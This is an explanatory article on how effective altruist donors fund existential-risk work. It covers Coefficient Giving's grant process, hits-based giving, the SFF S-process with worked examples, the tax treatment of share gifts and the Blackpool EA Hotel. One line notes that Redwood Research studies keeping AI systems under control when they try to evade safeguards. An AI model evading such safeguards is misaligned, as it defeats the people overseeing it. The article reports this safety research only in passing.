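# How effective altruist donors fund existential-risk work: grants, buildings, cryptocurrency, company shares and personal gifts

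## Who pays for existential-risk work, and the forms a gift can take

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Non-profits that try to reduce such risks work mainly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics. Most of their money comes from a few wealthy donors, many with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good, and to act on them. Besides making cash grants, these donors have bought buildings, lent money against property, given cryptocurrency and pledged shares in AI companies. The legal form a donor chooses determines who owns such an asset after the gift and who may decide what happens to it.

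### What the money buys

Existential-risk work consists largely of research, training and policy advice, so the money goes mainly to salaries and, increasingly, computing power. The largest grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes recent grants. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control even when they try to evade safeguards, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, received $160 million, and a planned institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety received a first $10 million.

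Other grants pay to bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact runs online courses, and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. People attending courses, fellowships and workshops need places to meet and sleep, so donors have bought hotels and a manor house.

Spending has grown very fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety work in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

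### Why a few donors supply most of it

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by a charitable funding platform, lists what each major funder gave in 2025. The total is about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. The funders' expected totals for 2026 come to roughly $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient's $1 billion is 54%. This drop in Coefficient's share may overstate how much the field is spreading its risk, because several of the 2026 figures are targets, some money appears under two names, and the funders are less separate than the list suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune backs Coefficient Giving, also put $29 million into the 2026 main round of another fund on the list. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, about $1 billion of Coefficient's AI grants in 2026 should come from Good Ventures, the foundation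 of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and dozens of other donors should add to that.

One reason is that nobody can buy protection from extinction for themselves alone. The benefit goes to everyone, including people not yet born, so there are few customers to charge. Coefficient argues more narrowly that companies have little commercial reason to produce public data on AI models.

Few rich people give at this scale to any cause while they are still working. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, describes "a tendency toward modest giving or inaction" among them early on. Even fewer fund existential-risk work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to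 AI safety in 2024. Grants on this scale also require staff who can judge technical proposals. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its own growth, so a newcomer with money but no staff has good reason to go to an existing adviser.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it holds "a concentrated share" of the funding and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. Concentration is a particular problem in policy work, where an organisation's funders affect how politicians receive it, and many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. Concentration also gives one grantmaker great influence over the field's funding bar, which is the minimum good per dollar that a grantmaker requires to fund something.

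The later cases involve a few donors. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna give mostly on Coefficient's advice. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses a structured procedure to recommend grants to donors. Greg Colbourn bought a hotel in Blackpool. Sam Bankman-Fried gave money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave away Shiba Inu tokens. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80% of their shares.

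### Forms of giving, and who controls the asset

| Form | What the donor does | Who owns the asset afterwards | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | Pays a charity for its general work | The charity | Its board, for any of its charitable purposes |
| Restricted grant | Pays a charity for a stated purpose | The charity | Its board, within that purpose |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Pays an existing charity to house a project that has no legal body of its own | The sponsoring charity | The project's staff from day to day; the sponsor's board in the end |
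| Donor-advised fund (DAF) | Gives irrevocably to an account at a public charity and recommends grants later | The public charity | The public charity, which nearly always follows the donor's recommendations |
| Private foundation | Endows a charity of their own | The foundation | Its board, where the donor and family may sit |
| Charitable loan | Lends to a charity at low or no interest | The charity owns what it buys; the lender owns the debt | The charity, within the loan terms |
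| Gift of property | Transfers title to land or a building | The charity | Its board, subject to any conditions in the deed |
| Gift of shares or tokens | Transfers the asset without selling it | The charity | Its board, which chooses when to sell unless a lock-up applies |

A restricted grant limits how the recipient can use the money. A charity that accepts $5 million for a building cannot spend it on salaries when its plans change, unless the donor agrees or a court or regulator lifts the restriction. If the charity later sells the building, the grant agreement determines what happens to the money, and a donor who wants a say in the sale has to write that into the agreement at the start.

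Fiscal sponsorship exists largely because tax law favours gifts to established charities. Under the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, US donors get no deduction for gifts to individuals, most foreign organisations, political groups or groups whose purpose is to lobby for changes in the law. A researcher without an organisation therefore needs a charity to receive the money, sign the contracts and employ the staff. The charity must have real discretion over the gift, so a donor cannot deduct money set aside for one named person. In the usual arrangement the sponsor also owns the project's assets, so the sponsor's debts, lawsuits and changes of mind can affect the project. Effective Ventures (EV), formerly the Centre for Effective Altruism, housed many EA projects and was the legal owner of Wytham Abbey, the manor house near Oxford.

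A donor who wants lasting control will usually prefer a private foundation to a donor-advised fund, although foundations are more tightly regulated. US foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, while federal law sets no minimum for a donor-advised fund. Congress also taxes self-dealing. As The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits* explains, this includes supplying goods, services or facilities between a foundation and its insiders, so a founder cannot use a building the foundation owns as a second home.

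A loan differs from the other forms because the lender expects the principal back, while the IRS defines a contribution as something given without expecting anything of equal value in return. The lender gives up interest and takes on the risk of default. Unlike a grantmaker, a lender whose loan is secured on a building can take the building if the charity cannot repay.

Donors also give things that are hard to value because they have no ready market. The chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing time to UK safety research over five years. It values the commitment at $250 million, a figure that depends on the price it sets for its own product. Other gifts take the form of private shares. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they now donate the equity by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund, so that they have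 no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. The value of those shares will be uncertain until someone buys them.

A pledge does not transfer any assets. The Anthropic founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but the headline of Canelakes's article (2026) describes it as "voluntary, revocable". The founders keep their shares and the voting rights until they sign the shares over. Even a completed gift may have to be returned if the donor had no right to the money. When a donor goes bankrupt, the people winding up the estate may demand repayment from charities that received the donor's money, a process known as clawback.

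### The tax arithmetic of giving shares

Suppose a Californian donor in the top tax bracket has $1 million of shares, has held them for more than a year and paid nothing for them (a cost basis of zero). Founders and early employees of successful companies are often close to this position.

On a sale, the whole $1 million counts as gain. The federal government takes 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on net investment income. The 20% rate applies to couples with taxable income above $613,700 in 2026, according to Kiplinger's *Updated Capital Gains Tax Thresholds for 2026*. California taxes gains at the same rates as wages, up to 12.3%, plus 1% on income above $1 million, according to AARP's *California State Taxes*. The total is 37.1%. California's share looks likely to last, because voters approved a high-income tax measure in November 2026 that keeps the state's top rates from expiring in 2031, according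 to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026).

A donor who sells the shares first pays $371,000 in tax and has $629,000 left to give. If the donor transfers the shares instead, neither the donor nor the tax-exempt charity pays tax on the gain, so the charity can sell them for the full $1 million and receives 59% more.

The donor may then deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income, including the gain that nobody has paid tax on. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* calls this a double benefit. In 2026 federal law limits the deduction in three ways:

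- A ceiling. Gifts of long-term appreciated property to a public charity are deductible up to 30% of the donor's adjusted gross income (AGI), and gifts to a private foundation up to 20%. For cash the figures are 60% and 30%, in the table that the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gives. The donor can carry any excess forward for five years. Donor-advised funds count as public charities.
- A floor. Since January 2026 donors can deduct only what exceeds 0.5% of AGI. If they give both shares and cash to public charities, the floor comes off the shares first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New limitations on charitable deductions take effect in 2026* (2025).
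- A cap on value. People in the 37% bracket lose 2/37 of the deduction, and 37% × (1 − 2/37) = 35%. Each dollar deducted saves them 35 cents.

Suppose the Californian also has $10 million of salary this year. Leaving California's own deduction aside, the two routes compare as follows.

| | Sell, pay the tax, give the cash | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $371,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
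| Donor's AGI | $11,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Floor (0.5% of AGI) | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| Deduction allowed | $574,000 | $950,000 |
| Federal tax saved at 35% | $200,900 | $332,500 |

If the donor had sold the shares and kept the proceeds, they would have had $629,000. Giving the shares away saves them $332,500, so the gift costs them the difference, $296,500. The donor gives up about 30 cents for each dollar the charity receives, and the federal and state treasuries forgo the rest, which is why some members of Congress object. The tax advantage is smaller for a donor who planned to hold the shares for life. They would never have paid the $371,000, because US law wipes out the untaxed gain when an owner dies and heirs inherit.

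For founders, relief from tax on the gain matters more than the deduction. If the same donor gives $30 million of shares, the ceiling allows a deduction of $3 million a year, for the year of the gift and the next five, and the floor reduces that to $2.95 million. The deductions total $17.7 million and save about $6.2 million in tax; the remaining $12.3 million is never deductible. The donor also avoids $11.1 million in tax on the gain, and this relief has no ceiling.

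The tax benefit also depends on the timing of the gift and who receives it. A donor who agrees to a binding sale before making the gift will usually still owe the tax. Donors who give unlisted shares or crypto tokens to a private foundation can deduct only what they paid for them, which here is zero. If they give the same assets to a donor-advised fund, they can deduct the appraised value, which gives the staff of private companies a strong reason to use these funds. The IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* requires a qualified appraisal for most non-cash gifts above $5,000, and for gifts above $500,000 the donor must attach the appraisal to the tax return. Listed shares need no appraisal because they have a market price.

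### What it costs to own a venue

The price of a building is a poor guide to what it costs a charity, since the charity can sell it again. Over the whole period of ownership,

net cost = P + W + R + F − I − S

where P is the purchase price with fees, W the building works, R the running costs, F the return forgone on the capital, I the income from outside hirers and S the resale value after selling costs. F is an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money.

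A hypothetical charity buys a conference house for $10 million, spends $2 million on building work and keeps it for five years. It pays $1 million a year in running costs and receives $800,000 a year from outside hirers. At 5% simple interest, the $12 million would have earned $3 million over the five years. The charity then sells the house for $11 million. Its net cost, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 2 + 5 + 3 − 4 − 11 = 5. If the charity holds its own events there on 100 days a year, and a comparable venue rents for $15,000 a day, renting would have cost $7.5 million over the five years, so owning saves $2.5 million.

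With the other figures unchanged, the saving disappears if the building sells for $8.5 million instead of $11 million, or if the charity uses it on fewer than 67 days a year. Advocates of a purchase have to forecast the sale price and the days of use years ahead, and the days of use depend on how often their own organisation will want to meet.

If a donor lends the purchase price without interest, the forgone return, F, drops out of the charity's accounts, but the donor bears it instead. If the donor gives the building itself, P is still its market price, because the charity could have sold it and spent the money on something else.

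The right rate for F, the forgone return, may be well above what a bank pays. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. In the example, owning and renting break even when F is about 9% a year. At 15%, the house costs $11 million, and the charity would have done better to rent.

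## Giving by grant: Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, and Jaan Tallinn's fund

Ordinary cash grants are the baseline for judging gifts of hotels, tokens and shares. Coefficient Giving's specialist staff investigate each proposal and recommend it to the funders, chiefly Good Ventures. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel of evaluators scores the applicants, and a procedure uses the scores to allocate Jaan Tallinn's grants.

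### From recommendation to payment

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, in over 6,000 grants. Its 14 funds cover global health, farm animals and housing as well as AI and pandemics. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name that November, it put Moskovitz and Tuna's part at over $4 billion. Either 2026 has been an exceptionally large year or the two totals count different things.

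A grant normally passes through five stages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. An investigator who finds a promising person or organisation talks to them and writes a short note, and a senior colleague decides whether to investigate further. The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator then writes a full case for the grant, and senior staff often decide within two weeks.

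Their approval is conditional, because the company that employs most of the staff, Coefficient Giving LLC, does not usually pay grants itself. It recommends each grant to a funding body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or its own affiliate, Coefficient Giving Advisors, which runs legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead, and grantees asked to cancel or postpone most of the rest. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for US charities and 76 days for foreign universities.

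Most grantees do not have to write formal reports. The investigator usually gets in touch about every six months, and a grantee that wants a renewal goes through another investigation.

By March 2017, Open Philanthropy had adopted a "50/40/10 rule" for how far senior staff had to agree with a programme officer's grants, which Toner describes in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. For at least half of the officer's grantmaking, senior staff had to understand the case and agree with it. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic checks for risk to the organisation. Toner argued that a small number of decision-makers can act on detailed knowledge of a field and take long-term risks without waiting for evidence that is easy to verify.

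Coefficient Giving has since gone further, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, 12 days after first speaking to him. In August 2026 alone they committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the part of this funding that goes to technical research was $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Nobody can yet say whether faster decisions have led to worse grants, because most of the large ones are less than a year old.

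### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy called its approach hits-based giving. It was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough, and it expected a few very large successes to make up for many failures.

Suppose a $1 million grant has a 5% chance of doing good that the donor values at $100 million, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is $5 million, which is more than that of a grant certain to do $2 million of good. A donor who makes 20 such risky grants, with independent outcomes, has a 36% chance that none succeeds (0.95 to the power of 20). With 60 grants, the chance falls to about 5%. The strategy therefore suits a donor who can afford many grants and will not abandon it after a run of failures.

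Coefficient Giving often cites MATS, the mentoring programme, as a success. The first grant, in 2019, was $250,000 for a summer programme that some students ran on the side, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes cohorts of around 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

That is a good return on $250,000 if the alumni would otherwise have done something else, but the figure does not show whether they would have. Hits-based giving is similarly hard to evaluate from outside, because even a grantmaker with poor judgement can point to one or two successes among thousands of grants and explain the failures as a result of taking risks. In global health, Coefficient can check its judgement against deaths or blood lead levels. Nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of a catastrophe, so for existential-risk grants its staff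 rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking.

### How the funding bar is set, and why it rose

Coefficient Giving has historically tried to move money between funds until the next dollar would do equal good in each. The funding bar depends on both the money available and the quality of the proposals.

The bar rose sharply after November 2022. FTX collapsed that month, and the funders connected with it disappeared. Shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook and the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had also fallen. Meanwhile more organisations were asking for money. Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments, a category that covered AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the EA community, and spent about a month working out a new bar:

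1. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. For any two grants, they asked which one they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes divided a grant into slices, because the second million dollars usually does less good than the first.
2. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years.
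3. They sorted the ranked grants into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
4. They chose to fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

By value, about 40% of the previous 18 months' longtermist grants would have cleared the new bar outright, and about 70% with the conditions. The organisation's best single estimate was 55%. It did not regard the other 45% as bad grants, and it expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise because there were many more good proposals to choose from.

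Open Philanthropy's staff set their bar for funding by working backwards from a budget. They had tried estimating how much good each dollar would do, so that they could fund the best grants first, but did not trust the numbers enough to act on them. The bar is defined by comparisons with particular past grants, so an outsider cannot apply it. Some grantees asked to see their own tier, and a few were happy to have it published. Others thought that publishing the tiers would take a lot of senior staff time and that readers would mistake a rough ranking of grants for a judgement of organisations.

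Funding can also return when a donor has more money. GiveWell had expected Coefficient's support to end, but Coefficient renewed it. In December 2025 GiveWell said one reason was that Good Ventures had more assets available. A charity can therefore lose or regain funding without any change in its own work.

### New donors, and the causes the couple dropped

Until 2025 many people treated Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as another name for Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* concedes that this was fair, given the organisation's origins. Under the new name, its programme areas became funds that other donors can join. It invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and those who prefer to choose their own grants can ask for a list.

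Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through Coefficient in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. That year's total from all donors passed $1 billion, so Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of the outside money went to global health. By the end of 2025, Coefficient's outside donors had done little to diversify the funding of existential-risk work.

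Moskovitz and Tuna had also begun to narrow what they would pay for. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not enter new ones by default. It said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities. It did not publish a list of the sub-causes, but commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum linkpost *An update from Good Ventures* named the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Some work connected with the rationality community, an online movement about thinking more clearly, also lost support.

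Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments. He now considered attention, energy and political influence scarcer than money, and he felt responsible for whatever his grantees did. He had not been convinced that insects should take priority over chickens, cows or pigs. He thought that research on digital minds was worth doing but that it encouraged people to think AI safety was about conscious robots, and he hoped another donor would fund it. He had first tried to remove individual grants, but could not tell in advance which ones he would regret. He would not leave the choice to the grantmaker either, writing, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement."

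The main critic in the thread was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind the LessWrong forum. He called the policy a blacklist of methods and associations. He thought that digital minds bear directly on technical choices about how to control AI, and that a willingness to follow strange arguments had drawn donors such as Tallinn and Buterin to the field. Moskovitz thought a less eccentric movement might have attracted a much larger coalition. Neither could show which donors had stayed away, or why. Another participant pointed out that most of the bad press about EA concerned AI risk and FTX, and that Good Ventures was not leaving AI. This counts against reputation as a reason for the cuts, but not against Moskovitz's complaint that he had too many things to defend.

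Although the sums were small for Good Ventures, they were large for some recipients. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on this money for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to support its insect research through 2026, but the rest of this work had no secure funding, according to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*. By October 2025 Good Ventures had relaxed some of its limits and would consider, case by case, right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future.

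The episode helps explain the 99.5% approval rate. The couple can rule out a whole category of grants before an investigator writes anything, so they rarely reject one at the last stage.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the grant as the start of a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, and he and another director would oversee its safety work. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it saw fit.

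Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money. If it did not, he argued, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI the public backing of a respected safety funder, and linked their reputations, in exchange for a board seat.

Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs…*. He said the board seat lasted a few years and let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. A defender commenting in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* added that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to think about safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changes.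 The commenter also thought critics were wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

If OpenAI would have grown just as fast without the $30 million, the grant did little to speed up a risky technology. But that would strengthen Hoffman's point, because the endorsement would then be the main thing OpenAI received. The case for the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, and there is little public evidence of that. Open Philanthropy's formal influence ended with its board seat, while OpenAI went on to become one of the leading AI companies.

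### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no endowment. It organises rounds in which evaluators, called recommenders, advise a funder on where to give. Tallinn is the main funder, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined him in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). The S in S-process stands for simulation. In outline, a round runs as follows:

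1. Organisations apply. To be sure of a place in the round, an applicant must first win a Speculation Grant, an early payment that arrives before the round is over.
2. For each applicant, every recommender states what the first dollar would be worth, how much money the applicant could have before another dollar was worth nothing, and, if they wish, how the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss the applicants and revise their numbers.
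4. The funder reads the notes, watches recordings of the discussions and draws a similar curve for each recommender. The curve states how much the funder values the first dollar that this person directs, and how quickly that value falls.
5. A program gives out the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and from there to the applicant whom that recommender values most.
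6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Only the relative sizes of a recommender's scores matter, so nobody can direct more money by doubling all their numbers.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two recommenders, Ada and Ben. The applicants are a research lab, a training course and a policy group. The money goes out $10,000 at a time. The table shows what each recommender thinks the next $10,000 is worth to an applicant, given what that applicant has already received from both recommenders.

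| Already received | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada on the lab | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ada on the course | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ada on the policy group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The funder trusts Ada slightly more. Ada's first turn is worth 10 to the funder and Ben's is worth 8, and each value drops by 1 every time that person takes a turn. If the values are tied, Ada goes first.

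| Turn | Funder's value for Ada, Ben | Who chooses | Best two options | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8 | Ada | Lab 10, course 7 | Lab |
| 2 | 9, 8 | Ada | Lab 8, course 7 | Lab |
| 3 | 8, 8 | Ada | Course 7, lab 6 | Course |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Ben | Policy group 9, course 4 | Policy group |
| 5 | 7, 7 | Ada | Lab 6, course 5 | Lab |
| 6 | 6, 7 | Ben | Policy group 7, course 4 | Policy group |
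| 7 | 6, 6 | Ada | Course 5, lab 4 | Course |
| 8 | 5, 6 | Ben | Policy group 5, course 2 | Policy group |
| 9 | 5, 5 | Ada | Lab 4, course 3 | Lab |
| 10 | 4, 5 | Ben | Policy group 3, course 2 | Policy group |

The lab and the policy group each get $40,000. The course gets the smallest grant, $20,000, even though it is the only applicant that both recommenders like. If the funder had averaged the two sets of scores, the course and the policy group would each have received $30,000. A committee that funded only what both members supported would have funded the course alone.

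The designers intended this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than projects that excite all of them. This follows the reasoning behind hits-based giving, since unusual projects rarely win over a whole committee. The drawback is that Ada's zero does not restrain Ben. If she thought the policy group was harmful, she would have to persuade him in discussion, or persuade the funder to trust him less or cut the grant at the end.

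### The 2025 round and Tallinn's commitments

Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, six on the main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, for fairness and for freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the total recommended at $34.33 million, against a forecast of $10 million to $20 million. Another $0.59 million had already gone out in Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendation, so SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million in all. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by subject, with 86% of the money going to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

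About $9.7 million of the $34.92 million was not certain to be paid, because it consisted of matching pledges. Under this new feature, Tallinn promised to add to outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit. SFF hoped the pledges would bring in other donors and make its grantees less dependent on SFF. Applicants that accepted matching money scored better in the procedure, which counted the outside donations they would have to raise.

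One enthusiastic group can greatly affect which organisations get funded. The three recommenders on the freedom track directed $13.99 million, several times the forecast of $2 million to $4 million and almost as much as the six on the main track. They accounted for $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI. The main track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, although its members included MIRI's two most senior leaders. SFF also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose scores are the average of everyone else's. It directed $3.58 million, including most of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI, so applicants with broad but moderate support could still get funding.

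Many recipients had no legal entity of their own. The researcher John Wentworth's $258,000 grant, for instance, was payable to his fiscal sponsor, Lightcone Infrastructure.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million, with results due in the autumn. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, roughly estimates Tallinn's fortune at $900 million and SFF's distributions since 2019 at $141 million. If his fortune is about that size, the 2025 round would have cost him at most about 4% of it. He also gives outside these rounds, and he lent money to buy a Berkeley hotel that became the Lighthaven conference venue.

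### Speed, independence and dependence on one fortune

An applicant that already has an investigator's interest will usually get an answer sooner from Coefficient Giving, which can decide at any time of year. SFF decides in rounds and relies on Speculation Grants to help applicants while they wait. Before it announced its 2025 recommendations, it had already paid out $6.15 million of them through these grants. Coefficient can also promise money for several years, as it did for Redwood Research. An SFF grantee has to persuade a new panel each time, and Longterm Wiki notes that SFF's allocations can vary widely from year to year.

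SFF involves more people in each decision. If a Coefficient investigator dislikes a proposal, the applicant may have nobody else there to ask, whereas an SFF applicant needs only one supporter out of several. But both rely on people from the same small field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that investigators often have close ties to funders and grantees in their area, and required them to disclose close relationships. SFF's recommenders include people who run organisations that apply to it.

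Donors still exercise their own judgement in both systems. Tallinn issues guidance on his priorities, decides how far to trust each recommender and can change the final amounts. Moskovitz and Tuna set limits on whole subjects. But SFF makes the recommenders' influence easier to see by publishing how much each track and the simulated recommender contributed to a grant. Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant years ago, and critics complain that it explains even grants of more than $10 million only briefly.

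Habryka, who had worked on SFF, also accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging attempts to build alternatives to itself. He said its staff had treated his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a related scheme meant to attract new donors, as a waste of time. Another participant replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that helped him give, and that a scheme funded by Open Philanthropy would not be truly independent of it. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He had believed that FTX was the beginning of a broader group of donors, and began worrying about the problem again when FTX collapsed.

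SFF gives applicants a second place to apply. In 2025 it also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, a list of grants beyond those Tallinn was funding, to help other donors find them. But SFF is far too small to replace Coefficient. Its upper estimate for 2026 is $40 million, and Coefficient committed nearly nine times that to AI safety in August alone. The two sources of money are also not fully independent, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic and a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce what each can give.

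## The Blackpool hotel: one donor buys a building for free lodging

In May 2018 Greg Colbourn, who had made money in cryptocurrency, took over a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. He had paid £130,000 for it, less than 1% of the price of Wytham Abbey. He called it the EA Hotel and offered free rooms, meals and a small allowance to people who wanted to study or work on effective altruist causes. Colbourn wanted the lodging to be cheap enough that he could support people without much of a track record to show funders. The hotel is now a charity called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR).

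### From crypto gains to a charity's building

Blackpool's hotels lost much of their trade when foreign holidays became cheap. In its first fundraising appeal, in January 2019, the EA Hotel explained that many stood empty because the council had refused their owners permission to turn them into housing. Colbourn paid about £7,600 a bedroom. He raised the money by selling ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and later noted that he would have got twice as much if he had waited three weeks.

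He estimated that he would lose about £50,000 if the project failed, including £20,000 on resale and up to £33,000 in running costs over six months. He thought it was worth trying even with a 50% risk of failure, because one major success among the residents would justify the whole cost. This applies the reasoning behind hits-based giving to people instead of organisations.

Colbourn always meant to give the building to a charity. Other donors could then share the running costs, and he would avoid capital gains tax on the money he had put in. The process took two years. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered CEEALAR in June 2020. By October 2023 the charity had a building on its books at £135,000, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023).

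In 2019 Colbourn also bought the derelict hotel next door, for £47,000. The project was running out of money, and a commenter on an appeal by the EA Hotel (2019) objected that it was unwise for an organisation with few reserves to buy spare capacity. Colbourn replied that he had used his own money and that the building was a reasonable investment even if the hotel failed, but he conceded that donating the money might have done more good. The renovation took until spring 2023, and he had given the building to the charity by August 2024. The expansion increased capacity by 70%.

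The charity still depended on Colbourn after it owned the first building. He ran it unpaid until July 2025, almost full-time in the first year or so, and he still chairs its three trustees. He had originally planned for five, including a residents' representative. In October 2023 the charity owed £89,649 on a directors' loan account, more than the £77,235 it held in cash and cryptocurrency. The trustees counted those holdings as four months of reserves, but they would last that long only if the lender did not ask for repayment. By August 2024 the trustees reported no debts.

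### How applicants get a room

Colbourn originally hoped to avoid detailed applications and ask residents only to pledge to do as much good as they could. Now the community manager or any trustee of CEEALAR can approve a stay of up to 30 days. For a longer stay, one of them interviews the applicant by video and sends a report to a committee of trustees, staff and advisers. The committee estimates how much good the stay would do compared with donating the same money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. It decides by majority vote, but any trustee can veto an applicant.

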